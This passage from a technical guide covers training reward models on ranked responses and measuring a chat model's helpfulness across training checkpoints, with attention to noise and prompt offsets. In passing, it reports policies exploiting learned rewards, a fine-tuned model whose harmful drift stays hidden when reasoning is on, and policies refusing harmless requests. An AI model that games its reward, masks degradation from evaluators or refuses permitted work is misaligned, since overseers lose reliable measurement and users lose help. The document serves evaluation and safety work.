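The simplest solution is to leave out dangerous prompts and tell the ranker to consider only helpfulness. Wang, Zeng and colleagues removed unsafe prompts and responses from HelpSteer3 with a combination of automated and manual filters. An automated filter needs checking, though, because it may also discard harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as the one about killing a Linux process, and the safety team needs those prompts. If the team wants to keep dangerous prompts for another purpose, it should mark them and exclude them from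 the helpfulness average.

With separate grades, a team can also use the helpfulness grade alone. If a single ranking mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, the team has to have the responses ranked again to isolate helpfulness.

Even sensible rating instructions can have unwanted effects. HelpSteer3's raters of code had instructions to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their ratings picked the correct program 54.8% of the time on the coding part of JudgeBench, where only correctness counts and guessing would give 50%. The ratings were reasonable, since real programmers do care about comments, but they reflected more than the correctness that JudgeBench measures.

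The reward model can also learn the ranker's biases. Zhu and colleagues warn that their reward model probably shares GPT-4's preference for longer responses and certain formats. GPT-4 may also favor its own writing. In Devine's rankings, GPT-4's responses had an average place of 2.6 out of seven, while the next-best model averaged 3.7. GPT-4 was probably the best model in the group anyway, so it's unclear how much of its lead was favoritism. A team can avoid this uncertainty by choosing a ranker that neither wrote any of the responses nor supplied the policy's training data.

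A ranker's biases can help if the proxy score is only supposed to predict AlpacaEval 2 results. Using the AlpacaEval judge as the ranker should then make the predictions more accurate. But the proxy and the benchmark will share the judge's mistakes, so their agreement will be weaker evidence of what people prefer.

### Human labels or AI labels

Wang, Zeng and colleagues argue that GPT-4's accuracy limits the quality of a dataset it labels. They put that accuracy at 86.0% on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They note that reward models trained on good human labels do substantially better. They also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which had the strongest models, were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025.

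The limit is real for some errors but not for others. Suppose the ranker picks the wrong response in 14% of comparisons, entirely at random. A response that should win with probability p then wins in the data with probability

0.14 + 0.72p

A response that should win 80% of the time wins about 72%. The better response still wins more often, so with enough data the reward model can learn the right order and become more accurate than the labels it learned from. But if the ranker always prefers the longer response when it is unsure, more data only reinforces this preference in the reward model.

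HelpSteer2's comparison of reward models fits this account. It lists ArmoRM, a small reward model trained with GPT-4-generated data, at 90.8% on RewardBench and GPT-4 itself at 85.9%. However, Wang, Zeng and colleagues explain that GPT-4 helped decide some of the benchmark's correct answers, which weakens this evidence. They consider RewardBench outdated for this reason and because the best models now exceed 95%. GPT-4's role in deciding the answers also makes the 86.0% figure only a rough guide to how often GPT-4 is wrong.

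A fairer comparison comes from their own experiments, which trained the same Llama model on several datasets. On RM-Bench, where the worse response contains a deliberate error, the reward model trained on HelpSteer3's English data scored 79.9%, and the one trained on HelpSteer2's human preferences scored 77.3%. Two datasets that combine human and AI labels gave 76.3% and 73.6%. The human-labeled datasets did better, but only slightly, and the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses.

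Human labels also have faults. The HelpSteer3 reward model trained on English data was much less accurate when the worse response was longer. Agreement among raters was high partly because the researchers kept only the three ratings that agreed best and dropped samples where even those three differed widely.

The strongest argument for AI labels is their low cost. HelpSteer3 has at least 120,000 human ratings, each with a written reason, which would take at least 10,000 hours at five minutes per rating. By the earlier estimate, a ranker could order four responses to each of 20,000 prompts for a few hundred dollars at most. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) found that training with AI preferences worked about as well as training with human preferences on summarization and on helpful and harmless dialogue.

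Rankers have also improved a great deal since GPT-4 labeled Nectar. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) kept UltraFeedback's prompts and responses but replaced GPT-4's labels with new ones from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for nearly 90,000 pairs. A team could relabel Nectar the same way. The paper's experiment treats the new labels as correct, so it doesn't test whether people would agree with them. Today's rankers surely make fewer mistakes in math and code than GPT-4 did in 2023. It is less clear whether their preferences in everyday answers are closer to those of users.

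I would use AI labels for most teams' reward models and check a small sample by hand. Someone who knows the users can compare 200 pairs of responses in a day or two, without seeing the ranker's choices. If the ranker agrees with them on 86% of the pairs, the margin of error is about five points either way. That is too wide to choose between two good rankers but narrow enough to reject a bad one. Reading the disagreements will often also reveal a bias that doesn't show up in the percentage.

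A company should also read a public dataset's license before using the data. Nectar's license allows only non-commercial use, and OpenAI's terms restrict building competing models with its models' output. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 allow commercial use.

### Setting aside held-out prompts

A team should set aside its held-out prompts before it trains the reward model, and preferably before it starts adjusting the ranker's instructions. With 20,000 prompts, a sensible division might be:

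- 18,000 prompts with rankings, for training the reward model
- 1,000 prompts with rankings, for checking the reward model and choosing among its versions
- 1,000 prompts for the proxy score

The last group, the proxy-score prompts, doesn't need rankings, so it adds almost nothing to the cost. It should be separate from the second group because choosing the reward model that does best on a set of prompts fits the choice to those prompts. Wang and colleagues, for example, kept 5% of HelpSteer2 for validation and selected the reward-model checkpoints that did best on it. The policy shouldn't train on the last group either.

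The data has to be split into training and held-out sets by prompt. If a team held out a random 5% of Nectar's pairs, each prompt would contribute about one pair to the held-out set and leave the other 20 in the training data. The reward model would then have trained on the prompt, and usually both responses, in nearly every held-out pair. For the same reason, duplicates and different stages of the same conversation should stay in the same set.

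With a ready-made reward model, it is harder to know which prompts are new. The binarized UltraFeedback has 61,100 training samples and 2,000 test samples, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). But those 2,000 are held out only from models trained on that version's training set. Nectar includes prompts from UltraFeedback, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a mixture of 272,898 pairs that draws on both UltraFeedback and WildChat. Either collection may include the test prompts, so they may not be new to a reward model trained on it. If the reward model's developers haven't published the full list of training prompts, the safest choice is to use prompts that users wrote after the model was released.

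## Training the reward model on the rankings

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary chat model. At every step, a chat model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B, and its last layer turns that list into a score for each token that could come next. Zhu, Frick and colleagues, in *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, made a reward model from Llama 2 7B Chat by replacing the last layer with a much smaller one. The new layer multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight and adds up the results to get the response's score.

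The altered model reads the prompt and the response as one text. It could give a score after every token, but the Starling code keeps only the score at the last token, because the model hasn't read the whole response until then. Training adjusts the new layer, and usually all the older layers too, until the scores fit the rankings.

Mistakes in this set-up can make the scores unreliable without causing an error message. The text needs the same user and assistant turn markers as in training. The Starling code keeps only the last 2,048 tokens, so a very long response can leave no room for its prompt, and the reward model then scores the answer without the question.

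### Two ways to learn from a ranking

Training needs a loss, a number that is small when the scores fit the rankings and large when they don't. One option is to split each ranking into pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, did this with rankings of four to nine responses. K responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model gives a probability for the outcome of each. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

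pairwise loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × sum over all pairs of log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula.

The other option treats the ranking as a whole. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the ranker first picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each pick, the chance of choosing a response is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores still in play. If r₁ is the score of the response ranked first and r₂ of the one ranked second, then

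P(ranking) = [exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K))] × [exp(r₂) / (exp(r₂) + … + exp(r_K))] × …

and the K-wise loss is −log P(ranking). With two responses there is only one pick to make, and the formula turns into the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the reward model gives four responses the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the ranker has put them in that same order.

| Pick | Scores still in play | Probability of the ranker's choice |
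|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 0.644 |
| Second | 1, 0, −1 | 0.665 |
| Third | 0, −1 | 0.731 |

The product is 0.31, so the K-wise loss is 1.16. The pairwise loss is the mean over the six pairs. Three pairs have scores that differ by 1, with a loss of 0.313 each, two differ by 2, with a loss of 0.127 each, and one differs by 3, with a loss of 0.049, so the mean is 0.21. A reward model that gave all four responses the same score would have a K-wise loss of 3.18 and a pairwise loss of 0.69, so these scores fit the ranking well by both measures. If the ranker had put the best response last by mistake, the losses would be 6.66 and 1.21.

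Adding 5 to all four scores changes neither loss. The pairwise loss still depends only on the differences between scores. In the K-wise loss, adding 5 multiplies every exponential in the numerator and denominator by exp(5), which cancels. So ranking more responses per prompt doesn't remove the prompt offset. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero, but a single shift for all prompts doesn't change the differences between prompts.

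*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two losses mathematically. Both lead to the right scores with enough data, but the K-wise loss makes better use of large samples. The proof assumes that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that only the new last layer is trained. A language model that favors the first response in a list doesn't follow Plackett–Luce, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

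The choice of loss probably matters less than the data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried several modified losses in *Skywork-Reward*, and the plain Bradley–Terry loss consistently did best. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared a reward model trained on preferences with one trained to predict helpfulness grades. The two models scored 92.7% and 93.0% respectively on RewardBench, and training on the grades first and then the preferences gave 93.7%. A team with full rankings can reasonably use either loss, as long as it handles the pairs from one prompt correctly.

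### Keeping each prompt's pairs together

As with Nectar, pairs from one prompt are not independent evidence. If a ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. Six independent comparisons of four responses could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those outcomes form a consistent ranking.

When the InstructGPT researchers first shuffled all their pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. With nine responses per prompt, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass could train the model on the same text eight times. They then treated all the pairs from a prompt as a single item in a training batch, which stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on validation data. Training also needed less computation, because the reward model reads each of the nine responses once instead of reading both responses in each of 36 pairs.

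Lambert points out that averaging over each prompt's pairs also keeps prompts with many responses from dominating. Without averaging, a prompt with seven responses would count 3.5 times as much as one with four. The K-wise loss already keeps each ranking together, but a team that downloads Nectar as a file of pairs has to regroup the pairs by prompt.

Many developers train reward models for only one pass. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that more than one pass can help, contrary to the usual advice. Their result doesn't contradict InstructGPT's, since the best number of passes probably depends on the data and the base model. A team can choose the number by keeping the version with the lowest loss on its 1,000 ranked checking prompts.

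InstructGPT is also an early example of using a reward model as a measure. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers for 16 passes and chose the final version by its reward-model score on validation prompts. Judged by validation loss, the model was overfitting after the first pass, but both the reward score and human ratings kept improving. The researchers also used the reward model to decide a contest in which two of them each had an hour to write the best introductory text for prompting GPT-3.

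### The Starling reward models

The Starling team trained two reward models on Nectar with the K-wise loss. They released the smaller one with the dataset and built the larger, Starling-RM-34B, from Yi-34B-Chat. Zhu and colleagues tested both on conversations from Chatbot Arena. The larger model gave the higher score to the answer users preferred 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the smaller.

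When Ai2 announced RewardBench in March 2024, it ranked Starling-RM-34B first and the 7B model fourth among more than 30 reward models. *RewardBench: Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the accompanying paper, gives their scores by category. Random guessing would score 50% in each category shown.

| RewardBench category | Starling-RM-7B-alpha | Starling-RM-34B |
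|---|---|---|
| Chat | 98.0 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 45.6 | 57.2 |
| Safety | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| Reasoning | 58.0 | 88.5 |
| Overall, including older test sets | 71.4 | 81.4 |

Most Chat pairs are easy, such as an answer from GPT-4 Turbo against one from the much weaker Alpaca 7B. Chat Hard consists mainly of trick pairs. In 134 of them, the worse response answers a similar but different prompt, so it can look good without answering the question asked. Both Starling models chose correctly in only 31% of these. The 34B model chose correctly in 92% of the 37 pairs that were merely close in quality, so its low score on the 134 pairs came from the tricks.

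The bias toward GPT-4's preferences that the developers warned of may be part of the problem. A reward model that has learned what a good answer usually looks like could easily fail these trick pairs, but the benchmark doesn't show whether GPT-4's labels caused the failures.

Starling-RM-34B's scores on harmless prompts are a smaller but more encouraging result for the safety team. On 250 such prompts with alarming words in them, it scored an answer above a refusal 93.6% of the time. Some other models in the comparison scored the refusal higher in most cases.

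The Starling models show that training on a language model's rankings can produce a useful reward model. Much smaller reward models have since outperformed these, so the Starling models are now mainly of historical interest.

### Training a reward model or using an open one

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. People checked some of the pairs, and language models used those as examples to label more. The team used language models and its earlier reward models to decide which of the remaining tens of millions of candidate pairs to keep or relabel.

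The smallest of the eight models scores 85.2% on RewardBench. Starling-RM-34B has more than 50 times as many parameters but would score about 83% without the older test sets, which later results usually leave out.

The table compares some of the Skywork models with two larger open reward models. RewardBench 2 has four responses per prompt, so guessing would score about 25% on most of it. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the worse response has the more elaborate style.

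| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 54.0 |

The last four models differ by at most three points on RewardBench but by as much as 44 on the hard part of RM-Bench. Liu and colleagues also found that when RewardBench scores rise from about 80% to over 90%, scores on other tests don't reliably rise too. A RewardBench score alone is therefore not enough to choose a reward model.

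The smallest Skywork model, with 0.6B parameters, takes very little compute to run but does poorly on questions with several equally good answers. RewardBench 2 includes such questions, for example asking for a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same and put both well above a wrong answer. The 0.6B model scored 34% on these questions, and the 8B Llama version scored 81%. Arbitrary differences between equally good answers add noise to a proxy score, and averaging out that noise would take more prompts.

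Training a reward model on the team's own 18,000 prompts isn't very expensive. With four responses per prompt, the data comes to about 40 million tokens, and training an eight-billion-parameter model on it probably takes a few hours on one machine with several GPUs. Good labels are harder to get. In an experiment on an early stage of the Skywork data, Liu and colleagues added public pairs to a small, good dataset. The average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when language models alone filtered the additions, and by 2.3 points with human filtering. A reward model that the team trains only on a ranker's labels is therefore unlikely to beat the best open one on general benchmarks, though it may still be better on requests from the team's own users.

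The main advantage of training a reward model in-house is that the team knows exactly which prompts were used and can compare them with any evaluation set. The underlying chat model may have been trained earlier on some public prompts, but not together with the team's rankings.

It is much harder to establish that prompts are new to an open reward model, even with a list of 40 sources. The Skywork team found that about 5,000 of the training prompts for its first models might have overlapped with RewardBench, so it removed them and trained again. For the 2025 models, only prompts from after their release in July 2025 can safely be treated as new.

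A good first step for the safety team is to use the 8B Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 to score responses to recent prompts from its own users. The team should leave out dangerous requests, because the first Skywork dataset, which the 2025 project started from, trained the reward model to score refusals higher when prompts are harmful. If the open model fails the checks below, training a new one is worth the effort.

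### Checks before use

Both kinds of reward model need testing on prompts held out from their training, with responses that the ranker has ranked. The basic measure is the share of pairs in which the higher-ranked response gets the higher score. Four responses to each of 1,000 prompts give 6,000 pairs, but pairs from the same prompt are not independent, so the margin of error should be based on the 1,000 prompts. At 75% accuracy, it could be nearly three points either way, compared with about one point for 6,000 independent pairs.

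A good reward model can score well below 100%, because the labels contain errors. InstructGPT's reward models predicted their labelers' choices 72.4% of the time, and two labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. The reward models may still have had room to improve. If each labeler independently made the majority's choice 84% of the time, two of them would agree on about 73% of pairs, but a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would match 84% of the labels. A team can estimate its own limit in the same way by having its ranker repeat a few hundred rankings in a new order and measuring how often the two sets agree.

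The researchers also tested whether the reward models had learned the habits of particular people. When they trained on four groups of labelers and tested on a fifth, accuracy fell only to 69.6%. A team using AI labels can run a similar test by having a different language model rank part of the held-out set. A large drop in accuracy on those rankings would suggest that the reward model has learned the first ranker's habits.

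Overall accuracy also doesn't show how well the reward model orders close pairs. If the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 from the earlier example were exactly right, the ranker would still prefer the higher-scored of two neighboring responses only 73% of the time, compared with 95% for the best and worst. The team should report accuracy separately for responses next to each other in the ranking. Testing on responses from two checkpoints of a trial run is even better, since the proxy score will be used to compare checkpoints. Accuracy of 60% on such pairs can be enough for a monitor, provided the errors don't favor one checkpoint.

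For the safety team, some test pairs should compare a useful answer with an unnecessary refusal. Benchmark averages can hide how a reward model scores such pairs. UltraRM-13B, another open reward model, scored only 54.3% on RewardBench's safety category because it often preferred answering dangerous requests to refusing them, which would make it a poor choice for training a safe chat model. But on the harmless prompts with alarming words, it preferred the answer 94.8% of the time, slightly more often than Starling-RM-34B. Its safety score is therefore no reason to reject it as a measure of helpfulness on harmless prompts.

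Finally, the team should compare the reward model with a scorer that always picks the response with more words. If the longer response is ranked higher in 65% of the held-out pairs, this scorer is right 65% of the time, and a reward model with 72% accuracy is only 7 percentage points better. The reward model might be right in 90% of the pairs where the longer response is better and in only 39% of those where the shorter one is, which is worse than guessing.

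Accuracy is worth reporting separately for pairs where the shorter response wins and for pairs of about equal length. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a reward model doesn't have to ignore length, but it should beat chance when the shorter response is better. If it doesn't, the team can add training pairs in which the longer or more polished response is wrong. The first Skywork dataset included about 8,500 pairs made to counter such biases. In many of them, the worse response looks well written but contains a specific error.

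## Turning reward scores into a helpfulness curve

Once a reward model has passed its checks, a team can score every checkpoint with it and plot the scores over the training run. Because the average score has no natural zero, the curve is easiest to read if it shows how much the average has changed since the start of training, using the same prompts each time.

### The measuring procedure

1. Choose a set of held-out prompts, such as 500 harmless requests from recent users, and keep it for the whole project.
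2. Before training, have the starting checkpoint answer every prompt, and save the answers.
3. At each later checkpoint, generate one answer per prompt with the same system prompt, temperature and length limit.
4. Score every answer once with the same reward model.
5. For each prompt, subtract the starting checkpoint's score from the new score, then average the differences.

The policy and the reward model often have different chat templates, and each needs its own. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, attached responses to the wrong prompts and measured how far their scores fell. For five of their six main reward models, the drop was more than three standard deviations. Leaving out the marker that ends a response shrank the drop by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of the five models that use one, so those models became much worse at distinguishing irrelevant answers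 from relevant ones. The reward model also needs the whole conversation. With only the user's last message as context, the final answer's score changed by 0.6 to 1.1 standard deviations.

Sampling at temperature zero would make the curve look steadier, because it removes most of the randomness from the answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose, because doing so changes the model's behavior and can make scores vary more from question to question. A policy that refuses a harmless request three times in ten might never refuse it at temperature zero, and the safety team would miss the problem.

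If the policy reasons before it answers, the team has to keep the reasoning setting constant too. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested whether it had become more self-interested or more willing to help with harmful requests. The model's answers looked normal with reasoning on, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but got steadily worse with reasoning off as the harmful share grew. Kaplan didn't measure helpfulness, but reasoning could hide a loss of helpfulness in the same way. A team whose users can switch reasoning off should probably plot a curve for each setting.

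The length limit can also distort the curve, because a policy that starts writing longer answers will reach the limit more often. Logging the share of cut-off answers at each checkpoint is enough to detect this.

A team that saves every answer can change the reward model later. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports how ten reward models, trained under identical conditions, scored the same responses. For the better responses, the median variance between models was 3.8 to 5.1, or a standard deviation of about two points. A new reward model can therefore move the whole curve, so the team has to rescore the earlier answers before comparing them with later ones.

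### What the prompt offset does to an average

An average score over many prompts includes the average of the prompts' offsets, which the reward model's training leaves undetermined. The effect is easy to see in the data for Rufus-Air, a chat model that Amazon researchers trained with public data and open-source tools. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score the responses in three preference datasets.

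| Dataset | Average score, preferred responses | Average score, rejected responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

Chang and colleagues warn that the scores have no shared zero across datasets and should be compared only within a row. If the scores were on a common scale, even the rejected responses in the first dataset would be far better than the preferred ones in the third. They may be better, since they are several times longer, but the scores can't show whether they are because the datasets have different prompts.

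The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a team changes its prompt set. Suppose answers to coding prompts average 12 and answers to casual questions average 4. Changing from an equal mix to 60% coding prompts raises the overall average from 8 to 8.8, even though the policy hasn't changed.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the average scores given by real reward models can depend on which prompts are used. They split 356 prompts from HelpSteer2 into a shorter and a longer half. All 17 released reward models they tested gave lower average scores to responses in the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings of helpfulness hardly differed. They also ranked five chat models by average score when the chat models had answered different mixes of prompts. Depending on the reward model, the ranking differed from the one on the full prompt set in 0 to 12 of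 20 trials. The chat models ranged from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and two checkpoints of one policy would be much easier to rank in the wrong order.

However, the offsets aren't purely random. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) had five chat models answer 4,000 prompts 32 times each. They trained a linear model to predict a chat model's average reward on a prompt from the prompt alone. With one of the reward models, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variation on new prompts. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest that a reward model may settle on a single scale because it trains on many prompts with only a few responses each. A raw average therefore contains some information about quality, but it's mixed with the effect of the prompts in an unknown proportion.

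### Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts

The offsets cancel when both checkpoints answer the same prompts. Pairing the scores prompt by prompt also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the raw scores have a standard deviation of 5, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1, and the team uses 500 prompts. If each checkpoint answered its own random sample of 500 prompts, the standard error of the change would be

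√(5²/500 + 5²/500) ≈ 0.32

With the same 500 prompts for both, it would be

1/√500 ≈ 0.045

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, so a gain of 0.2 would be too small to distinguish from noise with separate samples but clear with shared prompts. Separate samples would need 25,000 prompts each to be as precise as the 500 shared ones.

A spread of 1 is optimistic, though. If both checkpoints' raw scores have a standard deviation s and a correlation ρ across prompts, the differences have a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − ρ)). A spread of 1 therefore implies a correlation of 0.98. The table covers lower correlations, and its last column gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real change of 0.2 at the usual 5% threshold.

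| Correlation between checkpoints | Spread of the differences | Standard error, 500 prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.045 | 200 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| 0.64 | 4.2 | 0.19 | 3,500 |
| 0.34 | 5.7 | 0.26 | 6,500 |
| Separate prompt samples | – | 0.32 | 9,800 for each checkpoint |

The values 0.64 and 0.34 come from *Poolwise*, where Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the share of score variance that lies between prompts. They are the highest and lowest shares among the paper's six main reward models on HelpSteer2, which has two responses per prompt. This share is also the correlation between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Scores from neighboring checkpoints should correlate more strongly than that, but the responses are still sampled at random, so the correlation may not reach 0.98. A team can find its own figure by calculating the spread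 of the differences after the first few checkpoints.

Comparing paired scores removes only the effects common to both. Kaplan argues that a scorer's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they are the same both times, unless the scorer can't detect any of the change. For example, a bonus for long answers doesn't cancel if the policy has started to write longer ones.

### Telling a change from noise

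The noise in a paired difference has two sources. The policy could have given different answers to the same prompts, and the team could have chosen different prompts. If P is the variance from the answers, D is the variance from the prompts, and the team scores K answers to each of n prompts, Miller's formula for the variance of the average is

(D + P/K) / n

For a fixed number of answers, n × K, this is smallest when K is 1, so a new prompt helps more than a second answer to an old one. Extra answers help when a team has run out of good prompts, but they reduce only P, and the benefit soon levels off.

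The starting checkpoint is an exception because every later checkpoint is compared with the same answers from it. If those answers happen to be worse than usual, the entire curve will be too high. Averaging the scores of eight starting answers per prompt largely solves this, and the team only has to generate them once. If most of the noise comes from the answers, this also cuts the standard error at every later checkpoint by about a quarter.

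Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model. The safety team would have the starting checkpoint answer all the prompts again and treat the new answers as if they came from a later checkpoint. The average score difference should be zero, within its margin of error. If it isn't, something in the procedure, such as the template or the length limit, has probably changed between the two runs. The spread of these differences also shows how much noise would remain if training had no effect.

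A smooth curve can give false confidence. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a training curve shows only the noise in the answers, because every checkpoint answers the same questions. The noise from the choice of questions shifts the whole curve up or down rather than making it jump around.

Wang's example compares two training runs from the same starting checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 programming tasks. One run stayed ahead at every step. If the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, the lead could easily be due to chance. A paired comparison put the lead 1.7 standard errors above zero, just short of the usual threshold of about 2. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors. Wang worked only with tests that mark answers right or wrong, so the gain may be different for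 reward scores. Averaging neighboring checkpoints needs no extra test runs, but it blurs sudden drops, which are what the safety team is looking for.

To compare the checkpoints from steps 400 and 450, the team should subtract one checkpoint's scores from the other's. Their margins of error relative to the starting checkpoint are of little use here, because both checkpoints may differ a great deal from the start but very little from each other, which makes the direct comparison much more precise.

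With 20 checkpoints, a 5% significance threshold produces about one false alarm on average if training changes nothing. The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of the 20 p-values to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. A simpler check is to test a suspicious checkpoint on a few hundred prompts kept in reserve.

All these calculations treat the prompts as independent. If the set contains several turns of one conversation or several versions of one question, each group should count as a unit. Miller found that grouping related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

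### Reporting the change

The mean difference is the simplest summary. Score differences are in the units of the Bradley–Terry formula, so if the new answer to a prompt scores 1 point higher, it should be preferred 73% of the time. The standardized difference divides the mean by the spread of the differences, which helps when comparing reward models with different scales.

The win rate is the share of prompts on which the new answer scores higher than a reference answer, with ties counting as half. The reference can come from the starting checkpoint or another model. *Faster WIND* (2024) treats mean reward and win rate as separate training goals and considers win rate closer to what common benchmarks measure.

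A fourth option is to turn each difference into a Bradley–Terry probability and average the probabilities. The result resembles AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate.

These measures can disagree badly. The table shows three imaginary checkpoints, with the starting checkpoint's answers as the reference.

| Change on 500 prompts | Mean difference | Standardized difference | Win rate | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
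| Bell-shaped, with a spread of 1 | +0.22 | 0.22 | 59% | 55% |
| 50 prompts rise by 4, 450 fall by 0.2 | +0.22 | 0.17 | 10% | 50% |
| 25 prompts fall by 6, 475 rise by 0.4 | +0.08 | 0.06 | 95% | 57% |

The first two checkpoints have the same mean, but the second got slightly worse on nine prompts out of ten, and its gain comes from very large improvements on 50 prompts. The margin of error doesn't reveal this, since the mean is almost four standard errors above zero. The improvements may be real and valuable, for example if the policy has stopped refusing 50 harmless requests, or they may come from some phrase that the reward model happens to score highly.

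The third checkpoint, the one the safety team fears, has begun to refuse 25 harmless requests but improved a little on everything else. Its mean is still positive, and its win rate is the best in the table because win rate counts a tiny gain the same as a huge one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that expected reward and win rate are equivalent when every reward is either 0 or 1. Reward-model scores can take any value, so a team needs to look at both.

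The standardized difference can level off while the mean is still rising, because the differences usually spread out as the policy moves away from its starting point. It is also hard to interpret unless the report states which spread it used, since some reports may divide by the spread of the raw scores instead. With a raw spread of 5, the first checkpoint's result would be 0.04 rather than 0.22.

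The mean difference with its margin of error is a good main curve, with the win rate plotted beside it. At each checkpoint, someone should sort the prompts by difference and read the 20 answers that lost by the most. Doing this at the third checkpoint would reveal the refusals within minutes.

Separate curves for different kinds of prompt also help, because an overall score can hide changes. In an early run of Kaplan's test, the overall score across seven qualities didn't change, even though two of them clearly had. The safety team should have a separate curve for harmless prompts that sound dangerous. With only 50 such prompts and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error would be 0.14, so a few hundred would be better.

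### When subtracting prompt averages does harm

A result in *Poolwise* seems to be evidence against removing the prompt offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski studied how well reward models select data. A developer might have thousands of responses to many prompts and want to keep the best 30% for training. The responses are compared across prompts, so raising all the scores for one prompt can change which responses are kept.

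The main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, with four responses per prompt, each with a human helpfulness rating from 0 to 4. Six open reward models, each with seven to eight billion parameters, scored the responses. The 454 responses that each model scored highest had an average human rating between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one.

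The researchers then tried to remove the prompt offset. They had two small chat models write 12 new responses to each prompt, then subtracted the new responses' average score from the scores of the original four. This left the order within each prompt unchanged, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses and lowered the selection's average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models. Two Claude models used as judges also made worse selections after the subtraction.

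On HelpSteer, some prompts have better responses than others, which accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the human ratings. The raw reward scores reflect part of this difference. Subtracting each prompt's average score removes this information along with the arbitrary part of the offset. The raw scores are still far from ideal, because on HelpSteer2 the reward models' scores vary a great deal between prompts while the human ratings hardly vary between them.

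A developer selecting data has to choose between responses to different prompts, so differences between prompts matter. Comparing two checkpoints doesn't require that choice, because every prompt contributes one answer from each. Subtracting a prompt's average from both scores would leave their difference unchanged. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list the comparison of two policies on the same prompts among the cases that a shared shift doesn't affect.

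That result does matter if the safety team later uses its saved scores to choose training examples. Paired differences would be a poor way to choose them. An excellent answer gets a difference near zero if the starting checkpoint's answer was already excellent, while a mediocre answer that replaces a refusal gets a large positive one.

### The curve in the Rufus-Air run

Rufus-Air shows how a reward-model curve and a judged benchmark can be used together. The model started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which has 106 billion parameters, and went through eight stages of training. Only the last stage used the Skywork reward model. A policy can easily learn to exploit a learned reward, so Chang and colleagues put this stage last to limit the time it had to do so.

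The prompts for this stage came from HH-RLHF, the dataset with the lowest average scores in the earlier table. HelpSteer3 had worked less well in trials, where the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, so the average scores would have been a poor basis for choosing the dataset.

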